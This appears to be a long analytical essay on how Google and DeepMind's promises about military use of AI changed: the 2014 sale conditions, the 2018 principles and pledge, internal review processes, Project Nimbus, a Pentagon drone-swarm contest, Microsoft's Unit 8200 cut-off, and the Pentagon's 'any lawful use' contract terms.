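In April 2025 a journalist from *TIME* reminded Hassabis that Google had promised, when it bought DeepMind, not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. In his full answer, published in Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis said no. He explained that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, but said "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

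Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, objects in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner argues that Hassabis's claim and the announcement can't both be true. He recalls that many colleagues expressed disappointment when he pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel.

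In Hassabis's defence, he mentioned the update in the same answer, and he is right that the balancing test isn't new, since the 2018 text contained it twice. The distinction between custom and general-purpose work also comes from the 2018 text.

The best argument for him is that the balancing test was the real principle and the exclusions were conclusions Google had drawn from it. A doctor whose principle is to do what is best for the patient may keep a list of drugs she never prescribes. If new research shows that one of them is safe, she can cross it off without changing her principle. On this view, Google judged in 2018 that the harm from weapons outweighed the benefit, and by 2025 it reached a different answer with the same test because threats to democracies had grown and other companies' models were widespread. The remark that the list "may evolve" fits this reading well.

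The 2018 text makes the weapons exclusion separate from the test that balances benefits against risks. Google introduced the four exclusions as coming "in addition to the above objectives", and the balancing test was one of those objectives. If the weapons clause had only recorded a result of that test, it would have added nothing to it. Google also wrote an exception for large benefits into the item on overall harm, but not into the next item, on weapons. The natural explanation is that it meant to refuse weapons work even when someone could make a good case for it. Employees had demanded a ban, and a promise to consider such work carefully would probably not have satisfied them.

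If an ally under attack had asked Google for anti-tank missile guidance software in January 2025, the company's principles would have required it to refuse. A month later, Google could have agreed if it thought the benefits were large enough. A change that reverses the answer to such a request is a change of principle in any ordinary sense, though it may have been for the better.

Turner is right about the principles that Google published, though Hassabis may be right about his own values. Like Turner, Google uses "principles" to mean the published ones. Its February 2026 progress report refers to "our AI Principles, which we updated last year" (Google, 2026).

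The new text leaves more to the people who apply it, so Hassabis's personal values matter more than before. He told Axios that he was "very comfortable" with the arrangement because Google had the right committees and "the right people actually in senior positions" to think the trade-offs through. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

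## DeepMind's own promises on military use

DeepMind's founders raised the question of military use in 2014, when they sold the company to Google, four years before Google published its AI principles. DeepMind later wrote its own principles and signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Who received each promise matters, because the recipient can usually insist that a promise be kept or release the promiser from it.

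| Promise | Who made it, and to whom | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | Google, to DeepMind | DeepMind, or anyone else the contract gave rights to | By 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces |
| Operating Principles | DeepMind, to the public | DeepMind's own managers | Still in use in June 2023; by 2025 Hassabis was citing Google's principles |
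| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons (2018) | DeepMind and individual researchers, to the public | Nobody | Still open for signature |

### The terms of the 2014 sale

*Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015) reports that DeepMind attached two conditions to the sale. Google had to accept an ethics and safety board, and it could not let anyone use DeepMind's AI work for "military or intelligence purposes". The second condition was stricter than Google's 2018 weapons clause, since it would have ruled out even a program for scheduling an army's lorry repairs. But it applied only to DeepMind's work. The software Google supplied to Project Maven, TensorFlow, came from Google Brain, so Google could join Maven without breaking its promise to DeepMind.

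More than a year after buying DeepMind, Google still hadn't named the members of the ethics board. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wouldn't explain how Google chose them or what powers they would have, but promised to make the details public "in due course". He said he agreed with critics of the secrecy and had told Google co-founder Larry Page so. Google had been much more open about its advisory council on the European "right to be forgotten", which had a public list of members and held open meetings.

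*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hodson based on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, gives a fuller account. Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created it. One source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

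If this is right, the strongest legal protection covered AGI, which didn't exist yet and has no agreed definition. Google and the board could have argued for years about whether DeepMind had built it. Armies wanted much simpler technology, such as software that spots trucks in video. Neither company has disclosed whether the same contract contained the ban on military use.

The ban would have been hard to enforce in any case, because Google became DeepMind's only shareholder. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so they would be unlikely to sue it. The ban would have bound Google only if the contract gave rights to people Google couldn't dismiss, such as the founders personally or independent board members. Even then, the founders would have needed a court order to stop a sale to an army. They couldn't have claimed much in damages, because the sale wouldn't have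 cost them money.

By 2025 the ban had no visible effect. Perrigo wrote that Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. When he told Hassabis that Google had signed a contract against military use, Hassabis neither disputed this nor explained how the contract had ended.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, calls the outcome a "cautionary tale", because Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like the Pentagon contract would happen. That doesn't show that Google broke its promise, because the condition may have had an end date or an exception, or the founders may have agreed to drop it. They probably had the right to drop it, since Google made the promise to them and not to the public. To find out what happened, an outsider would need the text of the condition, its definition of "military", any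 later amendments and the ethics board's records, none of which Google has published.

### The failed bid for independence

The founders kept trying to loosen Google's control, and for years they negotiated over a separate legal structure for DeepMind. One of their ideas was to use the same structure as non-profit groups. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks in April.

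DeepMind had little bargaining power because of its finances. By Hodson's figures, it lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to cover its losses and supply its computing power.

Hassabis's real advantages were informal. His researchers were loyal to him and might have gone to Facebook or Apple without him. DeepMind's breakthroughs also gave Google good publicity, and Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, believed in the project. These advantages can disappear without anybody breaking a contract. Page stepped down in December 2019. Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who disputed Hassabis's claim about unchanged principles, says Page's successor, Sundar Pichai, refused the separate structure.

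Google's reorganisation of DeepMind's health work had already shown how easily a special arrangement could end. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's health unit, which handled sensitive data about British hospital patients. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and began moving the DeepMind team into it, and DeepMind disbanded the panel.

According to Turner, Hassabis concluded from the failed talks that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that it was better to have mutual trust and a seat at the table. There is some evidence for this view, because a board's formal powers achieve little if the people the company depends on side with the executive. OpenAI's non-profit board, for example, used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had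 threatened to leave.

Turner objects that a person with a say in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a wish to think well of himself. A board can keep minutes and publish its disagreements, but outsiders don't know what Hassabis said to Pichai. Turner adds that Hassabis had such a say throughout the negotiations over the 2026 Pentagon contract, which still included no binding limits.

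This is good evidence of what the seat achieved, but not of how hard Hassabis tried. He may have argued and lost, or prevented something worse. Outsiders can't tell whether he did either or never objected, and this is the main weakness of relying on personal influence.

Hassabis is open to some formal oversight. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his proposal for a standards body within the US government to govern the companies building the most advanced models. Google might find it harder to overrule such a body than a board of its own, but the body seems unlikely to stop the US military from buying AI.

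### The Operating Principles and the merger

In 2017 DeepMind said it started "from the premise that all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control", and accepted that working out what this meant would take research. Its Operating Principles were more definite. They listed four things DeepMind would not do, which closely matched Google's 2018 list and so covered weapons in general, not only autonomous ones.

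DeepMind (2022) said the principles had been at the heart of its decisions since its founding. The ideas may date from then, but the wording can hardly do so, since Google's list appeared eight years after DeepMind began. DeepMind also wrote that it continued to refine the principles as AI changed, so it had left itself free to rewrite them, as Google had.

DeepMind's list of exclusions added little while it matched Google's. If Google had dropped its list and DeepMind had kept its own, DeepMind could have refused work that its parent allowed. But DeepMind was no longer a separate unit by the time Google dropped its exclusions in 2025.

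The April 2023 merger with Google Brain made it unclear which products DeepMind's promises applied to, but it did not formally cancel them. Two months later, The Next Web (2023) still described the Operating Principles as ruling out autonomous weapons, in an article that quoted Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer.

Suppose a bakery that never uses nuts joins a chain that does. A customer with a nut allergy can keep buying its bread as long as the bakery keeps its own kitchen. Once the chain moves everyone into one kitchen, the bakery can't keep its nut-free promise unless the whole chain gives up nuts, even if the bread still carries the bakery's name.

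DeepMind's researchers and others at Google built Gemini, Google's main AI model, together. If the 2014 condition covered everything that DeepMind's researchers helped to make, Google could not sell Gemini to any military. If it covered only what DeepMind had made alone, it applied to a shrinking set of older systems. Google hasn't announced which reading it adopted, but its sales to militaries are consistent only with the narrow reading or with the condition no longer applying.

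Hassabis's answer to Perrigo also suggests that the separate promises no longer applied. Perrigo asked about DeepMind's contract, and Hassabis answered with the balancing test from Google's principles.

### The 2018 pledge

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. When it announced the pledge in July 2018, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) named Google DeepMind and Hassabis among them. According to Turner, DeepMind's other two founders, Shane Legg and Suleyman, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research and later became its chief scientist.

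The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". It has no procedure for complaints and no end date. The signatories argued mainly that machines should not make decisions to kill for which nobody is culpable, and that one group's actions could start an arms race that no international body can manage.

The pledge's signatories also called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. With such laws "currently being absent", they chose to hold themselves to a high standard. The pledge was therefore a stopgap, and because United Nations talks have still not produced binding rules, a signatory can't argue that the pledge has served its purpose.

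The merger with Google Brain made DeepMind's own signature harder to interpret. In 2018 "Google DeepMind" meant a London laboratory, and it now means the much larger group that builds Gemini. If the signature carries over, it commits thousands of people whose old employer may never have signed, but if it doesn't, an organisation can escape a pledge by merging with another. Hassabis and Dean also signed as individuals, and the merger doesn't affect those signatures. Turner notes that Dean had since publicly reaffirmed the pledge.

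### What the pledge asks of signatories who stay

American law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, so a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose doesn't clearly rule them out. Turner thinks the signatories who remained at Google after April 2026 had three honest options: explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held to it and why, or quit.

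One reply is that failing to prohibit a use is not the same as supporting it. A company that sells word processors to an army doesn't support every order an officer types on them. This is a strong point, because nobody could live by a very broad reading of "support". Chip designers and taxpayers both contribute something to weapons. University College London signed the pledge too, and some of its graduates presumably go on to work for arms manufacturers.

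But "support" can't be read too narrowly either. The signatories promised not to "participate in" these weapons and also not to "support" them, so "support" must include some help that falls short of taking part. The most obvious example is supplying something useful to a customer who is likely to use it for these weapons. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man who says he will burn down a house with it can't excuse the sale by saying he never approved of arson, though he would do nothing wrong by selling the man petrol for his car.

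The Pentagon is somewhere between these two customers. It openly wants autonomous weapons, and Turner points out that in 2026 it requested more money for them than for the Marine Corps. It also has many ordinary uses for a language model, and there appears to be no public evidence that Gemini is part of an autonomous weapon. The pledge's description would not cover a model that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. So a signatory could honestly believe that Google has not yet supported such a weapon.

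This belief is harder to defend because Google kept no way to check what officers do with the model on a classified network. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". That seems right about Google, which agreed to the terms that prevent it from checking. It is less convincing about individual signatories, most of whom had no part in the negotiations. They also contribute very different amounts to the model that the Pentagon uses. A researcher who predicts the shapes of proteins contributes almost nothing, whereas Dean was one of the leaders of the Gemini project.

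A signatory might also stay to push Google in a better direction. This could be an excellent reason to stay, but the pledge has no exception for it. The pledge is a categorical rule, and anyone who sets it aside because staying does more good is weighing benefits against harms instead of following the rule. Turner's second option then fits best, and the signatory should say that they no longer treat the pledge as binding.

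The reply about prohibition therefore rebuts the charge that every signatory at Google broke the pledge in April 2026, but it doesn't answer the request for an explanation. Signatories who accept the reply could give one in a paragraph, without revealing anything secret, by saying which uses of Gemini they would count as support and what they would do if they learned of one. This might annoy Google or the Pentagon, but without it nobody can tell whether a signatory has a considered interpretation of the pledge or has stopped thinking about it. Hassabis did tell Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that was more than a year before the contract.

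Because Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, it can't resign as an employee could. It can only explain its position or renounce what it signed, and it doesn't appear to have done either.

### The August 2026 changes

Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, and moments later Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run the unit as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. No one took over the title of chief executive. Dean was starting a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a social purpose as well as profit. Google will be one of its investors and will provide its cloud computing.

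Both men gave reasons. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted the time to "focus on the big picture". In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), a Google spokesperson said Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Dean told the *New York Times* that his new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

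None of these reasons concerns the pledge or the Pentagon. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) lists a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among the laboratory's troubles, along with delayed models and departing researchers. That is evidence of the mood there, but not of either man's motives. Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge by leaving, but accepts that no public information links his departure to the contract.

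Whatever his reasons, Dean no longer helps build the model that Google supplies to the Pentagon. Hassabis is still at Google, but he has handed daily management of the laboratory to someone who reports directly to Pichai, so it is unclear how much influence he still has. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

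## Internal review and customer terms: how principles are applied to a project

Hassabis defended Google's looser 2025 principles partly by pointing to the committees that apply them. Google's reviewers can refuse or change a project before the company launches it or signs a contract. Later, Google can enforce its usage policy or contract against a customer who misuses the product. Google has described its reviews in some detail, but outsiders have learned about its terms for security customers mostly from leaked documents.

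### How a project goes through review at Google

In December 2018, six months after it published its principles, Google announced a formal review of "new projects, products and deals". A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

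An undated one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, sets out four steps:

1. Any team can ask for a review, and the reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. They work out which principles apply.
2. They estimate the possible benefits and harms, consult Google's own specialists, and compare the project with earlier decisions, much as a court follows precedent.
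3. They decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision might affect several products, the executive council makes it.
4. They recommend tests and changes, sometimes after asking outside advisers.

Suppose a team wanted to sell crowd-counting software to a city's police. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a method, then on trial, for applying the surveillance exclusion to such cases. Reviewers first considered the end use, including whether the surveillance was targeted or indiscriminate. They then considered the user, since a police force raises different questions from a shop. Finally, they chose safeguards, which could include a contract term requiring the software to blur faces and later checks on whether the customer was using it as intended.

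The published surveillance exclusion was categorical, with no exception for useful projects, but in practice reviewers weighed benefits and treated it as something closer to a balancing test. Google credits the method with helping to show how "social benefit outweighs the potential for harm" in Dynamic World, a set of land-use maps made from satellite images. Hardly anyone would object to that project.

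The 2022 update lists approval, approval with recommendations and "more holistic rework" as the possible outcomes of a review. It doesn't list refusal, though the one-page summary does. The central team carried out hundreds of reviews that year, and most projects could launch if they adopted the reviewers' suggestions. Google held back some products, including a general-purpose facial recognition service in 2018 and the image generator Imagen in 2022. It at first blocked its image generators from producing pictures of people, even in internal tests. Users were disappointed, especially because other companies' models allowed such pictures, and researchers then found a way to permit faces that weren't photorealistic.

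Google has published a report on this work every year since 2019, as Manyika and Hassabis noted. The reports contain case studies that Google chose. In its account of the 2022 reviews, Google doesn't say how many projects it turned down, and it doesn't publish the decisions that serve as precedents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its reviewers follow those precedents, as lawyers can with a court's.

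Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a newer arrangement. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other expert reviews cover the applications built on those models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on long-term risks. The reviews described all concern launches, and selling an existing model to a new customer isn't a launch. The description doesn't mention deals, which the 2018 review expressly covered. Google may well still review them, but it hasn't explained how. It also says it monitors its "consumer products" for misuse, but these would not include a defence ministry's cloud account.

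### The external council of 2019

Google once tried to bring in outside advisers. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions such as facial recognition, and that Google planned to publish a summary. Vox, quoted in MediaWell's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, also listed military uses of AI among the subjects.

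Google's choice of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, for the council caused immediate protests. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reports that the economist Alessandro Acquisti announced four days after the launch that he had declined his place. Google staff started a petition against James the next day, and Time reported that hundreds signed. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it and promised to find "different ways" of getting outside opinions.

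The council would probably have made little difference to any particular deal. Google's reviewers had handled more than 100 cases in their first six months, and the council, meeting once a quarter, could have looked at only a few. Its job was to offer perspectives, and Walker's announcement gave it no power to block anything. The plan to publish a summary was the most valuable part, because outsiders would have learned which questions Google found hard.

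### Moving the reviewers

Google has reorganised its review staff several times. In February 2021 it put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In 2022 it moved the responsible innovation team into its compliance office. By early 2024 that team had lost its founder, Jen Gennai, and Google had transferred 90% of it to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to a Wired report excerpted by OODA Loop.

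In April 2024 Pichai moved other responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", he wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation, closer to Google's lobbyists. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose independence and access.

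Neither location is ideal. Reviewers who work beside the engineers hear about a project early, but they depend on the goodwill of the people they assess. Reviewers in global affairs are further from the engineers and closer to colleagues whose job is to keep governments happy, so they are poorly placed to refuse a government contract. The original review team also belonged to global affairs, so the 2026 move partly restores an old arrangement.

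### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google's exclusions of weapons and surveillance were in force at the time. Google has said publicly that the contract "is not directed at" classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services, and that its usual policies apply.

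According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), which draws on internal documents, Google wrote before it won the Nimbus contract that its services could be "linked to" human rights violations, including in the West Bank. It expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. It also noted that it was "not permitted to restrict" which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency, moved to the cloud. The contract reportedly also forbids the companies from denying service to particular parts of the government.

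Google and the Israeli government have given conflicting accounts of which terms apply. Google cites its terms of service and its Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights. But Israeli government documents refer to amended terms, which a finance ministry spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept are confidential. According to a second internal report, written after Google won, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" prevails if Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements. Google also saw little risk that Israel would break the Acceptable Use Policy, because it thought the policy was aimed at things like computer viruses and sexual images. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end the service, he said it could not do so under the tender.

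Google hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The contract didn't let Google restrict services, so it probably could have followed this advice only by declining to bid. But it estimated that the Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion from government and private customers between 2023 and 2027. According to the first report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the deal with these risks in mind.

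The following year Google consulted the same firm about its method for surveillance cases. The recommended steps are to limit the use in the contract and then check what the customer does. By its own account of Nimbus, Google had given up most of its ability to do either.

The documents are strong evidence of what Google knew when it bid, but weaker evidence of what Israel has done with the service since. Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about them. OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes an earlier report on the contract as a hazard rather than an incident because the report documented no confirmed harm. But a lack of confirmed harm isn't very reassuring when a supplier can barely see how its product is used.

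### The drone-swarm competition

Google reached the opposite result in February 2026, when it dropped out of a Pentagon competition with $100 million in prizes. The competition sought technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, turning a word such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful entries, but the company told the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, that it was withdrawing.

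Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported from internal records that Google withdrew after an ethics review. The full article, reprinted as UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds that Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing" and that several staff involved were disappointed. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid" to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and didn't address questions about an ethics review.

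The ethics review is the more likely explanation for Google's decision, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. The official reason, a shortage of engineers, is a little odd because the company had found the resources to enter and had just been successful. Still, the shortage may have been real, and the decision could have followed the review without resulting from it.

If the review was decisive, it is surprising that Google accepted Nimbus while its principles excluded weapons and surveillance, and refused the drone contest a year after deleting both exclusions. The wording of the principles can't explain this difference. A better explanation is what reviewers could know in advance about how each project would be used. The later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so reviewers could tell what the drones were for. Nimbus offered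 general computing to a whole government, most of which would go to harmless work such as keeping tax records.

Money probably mattered as well. The $100 million was the prize fund for all the competitors, while Google expected up to 33 times that amount from its Israeli data centre. Withdrawing from the contest was also easy, because Google hadn't yet promised to deliver anything.

Even when a project's purpose is clear, two companies can review it and disagree. Anthropic also applied to the contest, having judged that its proposal was consistent with its opposition to putting language models in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon didn't select it. The programme continued after Google withdrew, and OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies chosen to compete.

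Google also lost some of the benefit of refusing when it gave "resourcing" as its reason. An open refusal on ethical grounds would have shown staff, customers and competitors where its limits were. It would also have given critics a precedent to cite when Google agreed two months later to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can enforce its customer terms after a contract begins, as Microsoft did in 2025. On 6 August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. Its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI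 services.

Microsoft reached this decision without reading anything the unit had stored. Brad Smith, its president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't look at customers' content in such investigations. Reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. These supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

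Microsoft therefore had evidence of heavy use in its own files, but it learned what that use might mean only from a newspaper. A large storage bill doesn't show whether the customer is keeping phone calls or weather data. Microsoft was also under pressure from an earlier Associated Press investigation and from staff protests, after which a dozen employees were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab.

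The cut-off came 50 days after the article, which gave the customer time to leave first. The *Guardian* reported, in extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the story. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had enforced its own rule, but the surveillance may have moved to another supplier.

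Microsoft also kept the ministry as a customer for other services. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. EFF objects that a company that waits for a leak acts only after the harm is done. This is a good argument for checking customers earlier, but the cut-off still has some value, because a customer who knows a supplier will enforce its terms has a reason to respect them, or at least to pay for a move to another supplier.

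### Whether a written code changes decisions

Google also hopes its principles will influence staff before any review. In 2022 more than 20,000 employees worked on puzzles that tested whether they remembered the principles. An experiment on software developers gives some reason to doubt that people who remember a principle will act on it.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, affects decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They randomly assigned about half to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others only that the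 company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

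This doesn't prove that codes have no effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the standard error of the difference between two proportions near one half is

√(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.098

The true difference would have to be about 2.8 times this, or 27 percentage points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a single dilemma. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. The comparison group had also heard that the company was ethical, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance rather than with no message at all. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

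News stories may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing what happened to others in the same position. However, the study did not control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

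Later work points in a similar direction. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies suggesting that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020) examined student software projects that were required to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step ethical method. The students gave ethics more thought even though they hadn't chosen the method. The evidence comes from a small set of case studies with no comparison group, but it favours a compulsory procedure over written guidelines.

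AI agents now write much of the code, so they may also be the ones reading a code of ethics. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) searched 40,079 instruction files for coding agents and found ethical principles written as concrete rules. Most of these rules protect developers and project maintainers, whereas public frameworks try to protect users and society. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow the rules.

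None of these experiments bears directly on a decision like Nimbus. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that whether to build a tool at all is usually a question for the company, not the developer. Even an engineer with excellent judgement can only refuse to write a function, because Kurian approves the contract.

### What a review needs in order to work

The three cases differ in what the company knew and what it could do.

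| Case | Did it know the specific use in advance? | Could it see the actual use? | Could it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nimbus | No, the contract covered general computing | Barely, by its own account | Reportedly not, once it had signed |
| Drone swarm | Yes, the contest rules described it | It left before there was any | Yes, by withdrawing |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Probably not in full | Only through business records and press reports | Yes, under its terms of service |

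A company doesn't need all three conditions at once. Before signing, it needs to know the use and be free to refuse. Afterwards, it needs to see the use and be free to stop. Write r for the chance that a review catches and refuses a forbidden use before signing, s for the chance that the company finds out about it later, and c for the chance that it can then cut the customer off. The chance of preventing or ending the forbidden use is

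r + (1 − r) × s × c

Suppose r is 20%, because the product is general and the customer's plans are vague. If the company has an even chance of finding out later and can always cut the customer off, the total is 60%. If it has given up by contract the right to cut the customer off, the total is 20%, however closely it watches. The total is also 20% if the company keeps that right but has no chance of finding out later.

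The formula leaves out a company's willingness to act, which no procedure can supply. It also treats stopping late as equal to stopping early, which favours Microsoft. It does show why general-purpose models make review harder. They lower r, so a company that sells them needs to see more of how its product is used, and have more power to act, after signing than one that sells drones. On a classified network, s is close to zero unless the contract gives the company some way to check, which it has to secure before it signs.

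## Military contracts and the "any lawful use" term

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term letting the Pentagon use its AI for anything the law permits. In January 2026 it ordered its officials to put such a term into every AI contract. A supplier that accepts the term gives up its own limits on what the customer does, even if its principles include them. By May eight companies, including Google, had agreed to such terms, and the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, which had refused.

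### The 2025 awards and the January 2026 memo

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the company and the armed forces to exchange information.

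Google won its award five months after deleting the weapons clause, so its reviewers no longer had to ask whether a prototype for "warfighting" directly facilitated injury.

Suppliers' usage policies survived the awards, but on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to end them for every supplier in a memo on AI strategy. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes his instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

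An "any lawful use" term replaces the prohibitions in a supplier's usage policy with the law, which the customer had to obey anyway.

### Anthropic's refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute with Anthropic in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had already relaxed its usage policy for them. By January 2026 the policy allowed them to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

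In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

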